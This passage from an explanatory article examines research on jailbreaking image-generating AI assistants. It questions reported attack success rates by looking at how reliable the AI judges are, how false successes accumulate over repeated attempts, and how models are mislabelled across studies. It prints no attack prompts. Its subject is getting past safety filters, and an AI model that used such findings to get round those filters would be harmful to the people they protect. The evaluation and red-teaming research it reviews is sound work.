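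Very low rates are especially sensitive to false alarms. If an attack never works but the judge wrongly counts 2 percent of its failures as successes, the measured rate is 2 percent, slightly more than the 1.8 percent in Yu and colleagues' test. Such errors could just as easily inflate OpenAI's 1.09 percent, and the company acknowledges that its automated labels may contain some.

A very high success rate could be mostly false only if the judge counted almost any picture as a success. Yu and colleagues used two AI models as judges and report that the two agreed on every picture. The pictures may have been clear-cut, or both models may over-report harm. The paper does not describe any human check of their verdicts.

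A judge's errors accumulate when an attacker keeps trying until the judge records a success. If the judge wrongly accepts one harmless picture in 50, an attacker who submits 20 harmless pictures has a 33 percent chance of at least one false success, assuming the errors are independent. This matters less for Xie and colleagues' own attack, which sent GPT-Image-2 fewer than three prompts per request on average, than for some of the older methods in their comparison, which needed more than 30 rounds. Xie and colleagues also report that a manual review agreed with more than 95 percent of GPT-5's verdicts.

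### Which product the researchers tested

Yu and colleagues call their second target "Gemini 1.5 Flash (15 January 2026 release)". This label is doubtful, because Wang and colleagues had already tested Gemini 1.5 in 2024. The date may be the day of the test, and a newer model may have drawn the pictures, since Google had introduced Nano Banana and Nano Banana Pro by then. Without a better description, we can't tell which Google system the 95.45 percent success rate applies to.

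The label "GPT-5 (12 January 2026 release)" is also incomplete, since it names the chat model but not the image model. OpenAI had introduced GPT Image 1.5 a month earlier, so that model probably drew the pictures if the researchers used ChatGPT. OpenAI has since released Images 2.0, 2.5 and 2.6, and the 98 percent figure may not apply to any of them.

Mislabelled versions are a problem across this field. Examples include the doubtful DALL·E 3 label in the Inception study and the GPT-4.1 column in the UnifiedAttack study. An assistant combines several models and filters under one name, and the company can change any of them without telling users. A usable record would include the date of each test, the chat model, the image model, the mode, and whether the requests went through the app or an API.

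Independent retests could resolve some of these doubts, but few exist for 2026 systems. A search found no replication of *Beyond Visual Safety*, although its authors say their code and requests are public. The paper reports no response from OpenAI or Google.

Xie and colleagues retested Inception on GPT-Image-2, where it succeeded on 19 percent of one set of requests and 26 percent of another. This is well below its earlier rate on ChatGPT, but they asked for harmful text instead of forbidden scenes, so the drop doesn't prove that OpenAI fixed the weakness. A convincing retest would send the same requests to the old and new systems, try each request as many times without the attack as with it, and have people judge the pictures without knowing which system produced them. Outsiders can't run that comparison once a company has withdrawn the old system.
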